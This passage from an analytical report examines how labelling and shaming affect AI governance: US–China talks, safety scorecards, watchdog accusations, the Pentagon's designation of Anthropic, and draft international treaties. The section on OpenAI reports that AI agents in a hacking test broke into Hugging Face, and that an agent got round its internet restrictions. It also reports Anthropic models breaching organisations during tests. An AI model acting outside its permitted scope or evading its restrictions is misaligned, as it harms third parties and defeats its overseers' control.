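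The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization looks more like counter-stigmatisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025 and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Three days earlier, the White House had published a plan that promised to export American AI to allies and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. With the proposal, China in turn cast the United States as hoarding a technology everyone needs, and offered other countries a forum where China was host rather than accused. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

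China's case fits only partly, because China has not taken pride in any label and the new organisation accepts that AI needs governing. China may also have wanted such a body for reasons unrelated to stigma, such as selling its technology. If American accusations did push China towards it, they reduced American influence over countries outside the dispute, as they had in Cuba's case. Two rival groups might then develop different rules for testing models, although they might also copy from each other.

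Stigma recognition is hard to find. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" on superintelligence, but the ministry was being courteous about vocabulary, not admitting fault.

### How the United States has answered

The United States has rejected accusations in much the same way. In April 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that chip controls were narrow measures, not the technology blockade that Beijing claimed. He thus accepted that a blockade would be wrong but denied that there was one. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, made a similar defence when he promised to "de-risk, not to decouple". He also said that reducing American dependence on China "does not reflect hostility" (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, 2026).

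At other times American officials have attacked the norm itself. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally, and Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He announced the joint guardrails within days of that remark. The United States has therefore been less consistent than China on AI rules, and its response seems to depend on whether a proposal comes from an international body or from a deal Trump made himself.

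Each side also suspects the other of raising safety concerns to slow its progress. In September Trump said that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading", while Chinese commentators expected American talk of AI risk to lead to more restrictions on Chinese development. Reactive devaluation, the tendency to distrust whatever a rival proposes, could sustain this suspicion even if both governments stopped accusing each other.

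### Labelling someone else

Both governments worry about misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says small groups or even individuals could use AI to gain biological capabilities that once required an advanced state laboratory. Rivals can more easily agree on this kind of danger because they can condemn the culprits together without either having to admit wrongdoing. This fits Durkheim's view that condemning a deviant helps others agree on a rule.

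The United States and China have cooperated before by jointly labelling a third party. In 2002, when Washington wanted Chinese support against terrorism, it listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, as a terrorist organisation. China later cited terrorism to justify detaining very large numbers of Uyghurs. In 2020 the United States withdrew part of the label, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group existed, and China protested. The joint label made cooperation easier at first, but the two governments never agreed on whom it covered, and Uyghurs as a whole had reason to fear it.

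They could disagree about AI misuse in the same way. A criminal who wants an AI model without safeguards can download an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run and modify. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so an American official may see a rule against supplying criminals with AI as a rule against Chinese models. Brookings lists the approach to open models among the issues the dialogue has to settle. A joint condemnation of terrorists would be easy to write but would not settle that dispute.

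### Topics that expose little

Some kinds of safety work reveal much less to a rival than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges them by whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. It concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

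Verification here means checking that another party is keeping its word about AI, for example with a method for showing that a data centre has not trained a larger model than its owner declared. Researchers from both countries could design such a method and try to defeat it without sharing their best models. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a developer should follow before releasing a model or the facts an incident report should contain. A developer can discuss these with a competitor without revealing its technology.

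Joint testing for dangerous abilities is riskier. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains clues about what a weapon-maker most needs to know. The results would also show each government how far ahead or behind the other was. Sharing computing equipment could directly help a rival train better models.

Bessent's list for the dialogue is fairly close to the safe end of this range, because it covers best practices for testing but apparently not the tests or their results. The incident channel exposes more because it deals with actual failures, but an alert could leave out how the model works. Xiao makes a compatible argument from the Chinese side, that practical cooperation on safety should exist alongside competition.

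### Did accusations keep the talks narrow?

On the simplest reading of the record, accusations did not block talks. Officials met in Geneva after Biden called Xi a dictator, and again in 2026 after the memo on stolen AI. The talks became more ambitious as the accusations continued, moving from an exchange of views in 2024 to a planned alert system in 2026.

A pessimist could argue that the talks survived only because they required so little of either government. Neither has agreed to let the other inspect anything or to limit what it builds. Their most specific commitment, on military AI, is not in writing. On this view, years of accusations made it politically impossible for either side to trust the other with anything more, and without those accusations the incident channel might have existed since 2024.

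In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began working together on how to protect and keep track of nuclear materials. Both countries needed this technical cooperation on safety, but it ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Like the charge about distillation, this was an accusation of theft. It was not the only strain, however, because the committee published its report in May 1999, the same month that NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

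Rivalry explains the narrow agenda at least as well as labels do. Trump said he did not want to open American AI to China because the United States was ahead by a year or more, and he did not mention Chinese misconduct. A country with a lead would guard it even from a competitor that followed the rules. Similarly, China's most persistent complaint is about chips it cannot buy. The work on low-exposure topics suggests that officials began with the subjects on which they had least to lose, which would also explain the narrow agenda without reference to labels.

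The record is good evidence that such accusations do not prevent talks when both governments want them, but weak evidence about anything else. It cannot show much about the effect of a label such as "rogue AI state", because neither government has made it settled policy to apply one to the other.

Changes to the agenda of the talks would be better evidence. If a topic disappeared soon after a public accusation, while chip rules and the balance of capabilities stayed the same, the accusation would be the likely cause. Officials' notes could show whether they dropped a proposal because it would reveal too much or because they could not defend it at home. It would also help to know what China shares with countries that seldom accuse it. If China tells Singapore no more about its models than it tells the United States, American accusations are probably not the reason it withholds information.

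Once the incident channel is working, it would provide the most direct test of whether labelling a state a norm violator blocks cooperation. The two governments could keep a confidential count of alerts, and outsiders could later compare the counts for the months before and after one side publicly denounced the other over an incident. If alerts fell but incidents did not, that would suggest the denunciation had discouraged reporting.

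## AI developers named as violators

Researchers, watchdog groups and journalists also name companies they think have broken AI safety norms, but usually have no power to punish them. Some publish scorecards, and others accuse a single company of breaking a particular promise. Such an accusation becomes a label only if people start to distrust the company in general. Governments can officially designate a company as a danger, which limits who may buy from it.

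### Grading companies on their promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and openness. Nine more had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the sixteen had kept their commitments. It turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point for each question where its own published documents supported a "yes".

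OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13 per cent). The average score was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on their commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to copy it. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Apple had signed just five months before the cut-off date of 31 December 2024. Some other signatories barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct, and they don't show that Apple broke its promises.

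The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety industry body, had the six highest scores, each at least 60 per cent. Membership may encourage companies to keep their promises, but large companies with big policy teams are also more likely to join such a body and to publish documents.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety more broadly and grades companies whether or not they promised anything. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed the companies and gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

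| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Letter grades make small differences look large, yet newspapers repeat the word "failing". On the American scale that the institute uses, a C+ starts at 2.3 and a D- at 0.7. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. These margins are very small for scores based on seven people's judgement.

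Mistral, a French company that publishes its models for anyone to run, rejected the institute's criteria. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it said that the approach penalised open models, whose users can add their own safety controls, and that a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is also a risk. This reply goes beyond stigma rejection because it accuses Mistral's higher-scoring competitors of recklessness in return. Axios also notes that several of the graders are prominent campaigners on AI risk, which makes them easier for a low-scoring company to dismiss.

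### Did low-scoring companies change?

Five companies had a D or a D- in winter 2025. Six months later, Meta's grade had risen, Alibaba Cloud's was unchanged, and those of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen. These changes are weak evidence about the effect of labelling, though they are not encouraging. There are no ungraded companies to compare these five with, and the institute had added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, so a company could lose points without changing anything.

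Meta's rise isn't clear evidence for shaming either. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders who report dangerous flaws. But it also says that several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Meta could have made the same improvement to meet those deadlines, even if no one had graded it.

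Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered this time, whereas at first there had been little or no interest. The five companies with the highest scores answered, and the four with the lowest did not. It is hard to tell whether low scores were a cause or a result of not answering. Answering the survey is one of the indicators and gives the graders more evidence, so not answering lowers a company's grade, but a company that expects a bad grade also has less reason to answer.

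Nobody seems to have measured whether a bad grade changes a developer's conduct. The closest evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the scorecard that inspired Wang and colleagues' method. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. But the researchers invited companies to submit information in 2024 and revised the criteria in 2025, so neither change in the average shows what companies would have done without the index. A better test would grade a few dozen developers, publish the grades of a random half, and send the rest their grades privately.

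### Accusations of a particular breach

The Midas Project, a small American watchdog group, tracks AI companies' promises and says publicly when it thinks they have broken one. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework and said it would publish a final version within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that the deadline had passed. xAI published the final version in August. The accusation may have sped up publication, but evidently not by much.

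OpenAI has disputed a more serious charge. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as high-risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own framework then required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. The group argued that releasing the model without them broke a new California law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous. As with Iran's denials over its nuclear programme, the dispute was about what the rule required, not whether it should be followed. It also showed that the framework's wording needed to be clarified.

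Relations between OpenAI and the Midas Project were already poor. In 2025, during its legal battle with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and several other nonprofit critics for documents about their funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, denied taking Musk's money and said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute. Link and Phelan's point about power applies here, because labelling can harm a weak labeller more than the target.

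### Grok's images

The accusations against xAI in January 2026 came from governments as well as campaigners. Its chatbot Grok had been producing sexualised images of real women, and some of children, for users of the social network X. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. Musk said the critics wanted an excuse for censorship. X nonetheless limited the image tool to paying users and then stopped it from putting real people in revealing clothes.

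Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. They had asked for something specific that X could do quickly, and they could cut X off from its users if it refused. Their success is little evidence of what shaming can achieve, since until then it had mainly led Musk to complain about censorship.

The scandal didn't stop the American military from dealing with xAI. In the same week as the British investigation, US defense chief Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks. The scandal also didn't lead xAI to reform more widely. Five months later, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

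### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI has admitted to a failure that is hard to dismiss as a matter of wording. In July 2026, a large group of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. In August OpenAI published a technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and paused more training in September after an agent got round its internet restrictions.

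Rosenstock's model implies that a pause should be a more convincing apology than a statement of regret, because the company gives up more by pausing. The pause did not stop further incidents, but few organisations shunned OpenAI. In September the company began to release its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and planned to offer it through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. A senator opened an investigation into the attack. On 29 September OpenAI was among six companies that signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Governments and customers may have forgiven OpenAI because it was open about the attack, or because they wanted its models.

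Incident reporting seems to be the norm that a violator label is most likely to damage, though there is a little reassuring evidence. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September, after the outside reports on OpenAI. But a company whose models have hacked someone else has a strong reason to disclose it, because the victim may find out. For example, Hugging Face went public before OpenAI had identified the culprit. Near misses inside a company's own network are much easier to hide, and public criticism could do more to discourage companies from reporting them.

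### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, asked the company to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI makes possible.

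On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. In a post on 27 February, President Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. In another, Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles", and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. The two posts contain all four parts of Link and Phelan's definition of stigma.

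The department then designated Anthropic formally on 3 March under two different laws, so the company had to challenge it in two courts.

| 2026 | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions the appeals court |
| 26 March | Judge suspends the measures | |
| 8 April | | Judges decline to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Judge rules largely for Anthropic | |
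| 25 September | | Judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | | Government opposes a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, and its lawyers had since backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military had installed it. Lin also noted that Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

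The Washington judges were interpreting a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the department considered lawful and necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges cited earlier refusals by Claude, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

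The government's supporters have a reasonable argument about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, says a company may criticise the Pentagon and turn down its business, but a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from buying Anthropic's products for unrelated work. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

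The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but not ban it from the rest of the government. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, though Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought it probably would. That day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

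### What the designation did to cooperation

The dispute was over terms of use. Anthropic was labelled for insisting on limits that it regarded as safety measures, and neither court found that it had broken an AI safety norm. The case is therefore better evidence about the effects of an official label than about how to enforce safety norms.

At first, third parties avoided Anthropic even when they didn't have to. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude within days. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, many of them afraid of being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic was a clear case of stern judging, since it also targeted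 anyone who helped the company. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work. By then, customers had already reacted to the broader threat.

Some agencies did not avoid Anthropic for long. In April the company announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, and offered it for defensive work. Anthropic briefed several agencies, and Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks with White House officials. News reports cited in the order said that the National Security Agency and NASA, which had dropped at least some of Anthropic's services in March, were starting to use Mythos. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*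 (Curi, 2026) describes an administration still divided over the company in September.

Anthropic also kept cooperating, signing the White House accord on 29 September, four days after losing in the appeals court. Investors were not put off either. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, a record for a stock market listing, although the company says the exclusion has lost it billions in business. As in the earlier cases, the label did less damage where the labeller needed the party it had labelled.

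It is not clear how Anthropic could get the label removed. Michael said on television that the reason for it was "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do", which suggests that accepting the Pentagon's terms would be enough. But the government's lawyers argued in California that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin read this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have spared the company punishment. A target given both explanations has little reason to give way, because it can't tell whether doing so would get the label removed.

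The designation may have harmed AI safety norms most through its effect on onlookers. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so a developer considering limits on military use could see which behaviour the department preferred. In a court brief, 38 people who work in AI warned that the punishment would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. If onlookers learned a norm from this, as Durkheim's theory predicts, it was that suppliers should not set limits. Nobody has yet shown that another developer dropped a safety limit for this reason.

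### Would companies rather promise nothing?

Critics often object that exposing broken promises discourages companies from making any. The models of firms that refuse to commit point to a similar problem, and how far it applies depends on which companies a scorecard covers. Wang and colleagues graded only companies that had signed the White House commitments, so xAI, which never signed, received no grade, while Apple signed and came last. The Future of Life Institute gives its lowest grades for safety frameworks to companies that have published none, so a company can't avoid a bad grade by not publishing one.

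Meta looks like the best example in support of the objection. It had signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024, and critics had since graded it on safety. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

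Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, gave a different reason, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Companies rarely admit to fearing embarrassment, so his explanation isn't conclusive. It is plausible, though, because the code is backed by a regulator, and a signatory that broke its commitments could face more than criticism. In September 2026 Meta signed the White House accord, which nobody can enforce. This suggests that Meta is more wary of commitments that a regulator can use against it than of those that expose it only to criticism.

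The other signatories also count against the objection. In spring 2025 critics accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a safety report on it, and Google signed the code that summer. OpenAI, which also signed, had faced at least as much criticism. Refusing to sign does not seem to have made Meta less careful. Its safety grade rose between winter 2025 and summer 2026, while Mistral, which signed, came last.

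Companies have more often weakened promises they had already made. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Shaming could have caused this, because a company that expects to break a pledge can avoid an accusation by withdrawing it first. But some of the companies now make pausing conditional on what their competitors do, which suggests that competition was the main reason. Withdrawing the pledges also brought criticism, and Anthropic still came first in the institute's ranking.

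A company can also protect itself by making vague promises. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the meaning of an ambiguous sentence, and Wang and colleagues found the White House commitments so loosely worded that they had to write their own tests of whether companies had kept them. They recommend that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. This would protect honest companies from false accusations, but some of the companies that signed in 2023 might have refused to sign a more precise text.

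## How proposed AI agreements would treat violators and outsiders

Companies wrote their AI commitments loosely enough to argue later about their meaning. Governments negotiating an agreement can settle more in advance, including who may declare a violation, what happens to the violator, and how to treat countries that never joined. Several researchers have published proposals that deal with these questions, though none is in force.

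### Management and enforcement

The proposals reflect an older dispute about why states break treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most states intend to keep the treaties they sign. When a state fails to comply, the usual reasons are that the text is ambiguous, the government lacks money or expertise, or the necessary changes take longer than negotiators expected. Because punishment does little about these problems, they recommended managing compliance by clarifying the rules, requiring regular reports, offering help and pressing governments to explain themselves.

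Three years later the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high mainly because states sign treaties that require little of them. They called an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently than they would without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the larger the penalty needed to deter it. If other members have an even chance of catching a cheat, the penalty must exceed 4 to deter a state that would gain 2 by cheating, and 40 to deter one that would gain 20.

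This objection is another version of the selection effect. Governments tend to avoid demanding treaties that they don't expect to keep, so good compliance with mild treaties doesn't show that a demanding one would work without penalties. The planned US–China incident channel is fairly mild, since each government would only have to send warnings. An agreement to stop building more capable AI would be very demanding, because the leading countries would give up a technology they expect to make them richer and stronger.

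### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combines management with enforcement. Its members adopted a procedure for non-compliance in 1992:

1. A case can start with a complaint from another member, with a problem that the treaty's secretariat notices in a country's figures, or with a country's own admission that it cannot comply despite its best efforts.
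2. A committee of ten members hears the country's explanation and looks for an amicable solution.
3. The committee reports to a meeting of all the members, which decides what to do.
4. The meeting can offer money, training or technology, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including trade rights.

Early experience supported Chayes and Chayes. Many developing countries failed to report the required figures on their use of the chemicals. A group of experts found that these countries lacked the skills to collect the figures, and the members responded by helping them.

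In 1995, Russia admitted that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's 1996 deadline for ending production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals. The other members restricted its exports of these chemicals, over its objections, and tied foreign aid to its progress. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000. Their decision named Russia, but it concerned a particular breach and set out what Russia had to do about it. Because the members used aid and trade limits together, we can't tell from this case which of them worked.

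The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that have not joined, but a non-member can be exempted if the members agree that it meets the treaty's limits and it supplies figures showing that it does.

The procedure mattered less in the treaty's most serious recent case. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. An environmental group named Chinese companies that were using the chemical, but the members' decision that year named no country. China tightened its controls, and emissions fell. The members could be patient because ozone damage builds up over years and companies could switch to substitutes for CFCs. But a stolen or dangerous AI model could spread in days, and a country that gives up its lead in AI has no obvious substitute for it.

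### Four proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. A country would earn its certificate by adopting minimum safety rules and showing that it can enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The scheme excludes military and intelligence systems. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major countries could start the scheme and use access to their markets to attract others.

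A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects human extinction if anyone uses current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Like the earlier draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the treaty borrows from those on nuclear and chemical weapons.

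Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on deterrence instead of a treaty. A state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. Under the strategy, governments would also keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other "rogue actors".

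The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a discussion of "red lines" for AI among 76 experts at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025. Examples included bans on systems that rewrite themselves while running or launch nuclear weapons unaided. The experts did not agree on every red line, but they broadly preferred gradual steps through existing laws and coalitions to waiting for a global treaty. One suggestion was that governments license independent bodies to check AI models, and that developers whose models failed could lose their permission to operate.

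| | Who decides | What the decision is about | What follows | Treatment of outsiders | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Meeting of all members | A breach of a particular limit | Help, a caution or suspended rights | Trade limits, unless they meet the standards | Agreed steps and new figures |
| Trager and colleagues | A new international organisation | A country's rules and enforcement | Loss of trade in AI products and perhaps chips | Same as members that fail | Meet the standards, with help if needed |
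| Scher and colleagues | The US and China jointly, or one member acting alone | An act, with a presumed motive | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or force | No access to AI chips, and force as a last resort | Proof that the activity has ended |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Each rival for itself | A bid for AI dominance | Sabotage or attack | No membership to be outside of | No formal procedure |
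| The Future Society | Regulators, with licensed certifiers | An AI system's behaviour or use | Possible loss of a developer's licence | Left open | Left open |

### Where labels enter the texts

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues mostly condemns acts, but under one definition members "shall" assume that any unauthorised run that exceeds the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to leave no room for excuses, since nobody can know in advance which run would be fatal. But this presumption turns a finding about one act into a judgement of the actor's intentions, and an extremely serious one, because the treaty equates superintelligence with everyone's death.

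The treaty would also apply this judgement unevenly. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which must agree unanimously before it orders a surprise inspection or finds a violation. Each could therefore block a finding against itself or an ally. Formal findings would fall mostly on weaker countries that neither of them protects, much as the American list of rogue states left out countries that Washington needed. If either the United States or China suspected the other, it could still take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The Council would review these actions afterwards, but the government that took them could block any finding of misuse.

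The certification scheme uses the milder word "uncertified", but in its stronger version a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified (Harack, 2024, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*). A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one could then lose its own certificate. This resembles stern judging, which depends on everyone seeing the same ratings. A single certifying organisation could provide those ratings, but the scheme would work badly if the United States and China each recognised a different certifier.

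Certification also treats a country that never joined like one that joined and failed. Han and colleagues' case for leaving honest refusers alone is weak here, because Trager and colleagues are concerned with harms that cross borders, and Scher and colleagues with a danger to everyone, so both have a reason to restrict outsiders too. That reason justifies denying an outsider dangerous technology, but it doesn't require calling the outsider a violator of rules it never accepted. Scher and colleagues allow for this distinction in one case, suggesting that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections and declare itself bound by the agreement without formally joining, as it has with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

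Some of the Athens participants doubted that United Nations talks on autonomous weapons could succeed with so many non-democratic states involved, because they feared those states would block or weaken the rules. This prediction may be fair, but it judges countries by their form of government before they have broken any AI norm. A red-line agreement that excluded China for not being a democracy would leave out one of the two countries with the most advanced AI.

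### An unreported training run

Suppose a laboratory in a mid-sized country trains a model for drug research, using 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the model turns out to be good at designing poisons. The laboratory doesn't report the run. Five months later, an employee tells a foreign government.

The silence may be an honest mistake, because the laboratory believed medical research was exempt and the ministry had only three people to check every data centre in the country. Or it may be a cover-up by a ministry that wanted the model for its army. The foreign government does not yet know which. Chayes and Chayes would expect a mistake and offer help. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would warn that help after a cover-up lowers the penalty for cheating.

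**Under certification**, the run would have been legal with a licence. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring one for runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The foreign government takes the employee's evidence to the International AI Organization, which assesses whether the country can still enforce its rules. If the ministry penalises the laboratory and clarifies the medical exemption, the country might keep its certificate. If the ministry is too weak, the organisation can send experts or monitor laboratories on the ministry's behalf. Trager and colleagues cite a precedent from aviation, in which specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials in Kyrgyzstan after an international safety audit in 2016.

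The country is labelled a violator only if the organisation withdraws its certificate, and the label then covers every company in the country. A firm that sells hospital software abroad could lose its customers even if it had followed every rule. Such firms would press the government to reform, but they couldn't lose the label until the whole country did. Trager and colleagues explain how a country earns a certificate in much more detail than how it would win one back. An agreed plan with deadlines, like the one the Financial Action Task Force gives a grey-listed country, could fill that gap.

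The scheme would handle a cover-up less well, because the ministry could claim that the run had been a military project all along and was therefore outside the organisation's authority.

Under the superintelligence treaty, the same run breaks an outright ban, and the process moves much faster. The foreign government notifies the country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the United States and China can jointly order an inspection, and the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. If they find a violation, they can demand closer monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

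Here the country would be labelled a violator from the start because of the presumption about its motive. Officials who had misread a medical exemption would have to answer a charge of trying to build something that could kill everyone. In terms of the engagement threshold, other governments would consider the country less reliable just when they needed its help to find every copy of the model, and their voters might punish them for dealing with it. Any member that considered its evidence credible and the danger urgent could attack the data centre without waiting for the inspectors.

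Under the draft, the attacker must state publicly what would make it stop, and must not use the attack to change the regime or take territory. These limits give the target a way to end the attack, and they address the fear of being overthrown that Qaddafi's fate left in other governments. The target would still have to trust the attacker to respect them, which may be too much to ask of a government under attack.

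### Reporting one's own breach

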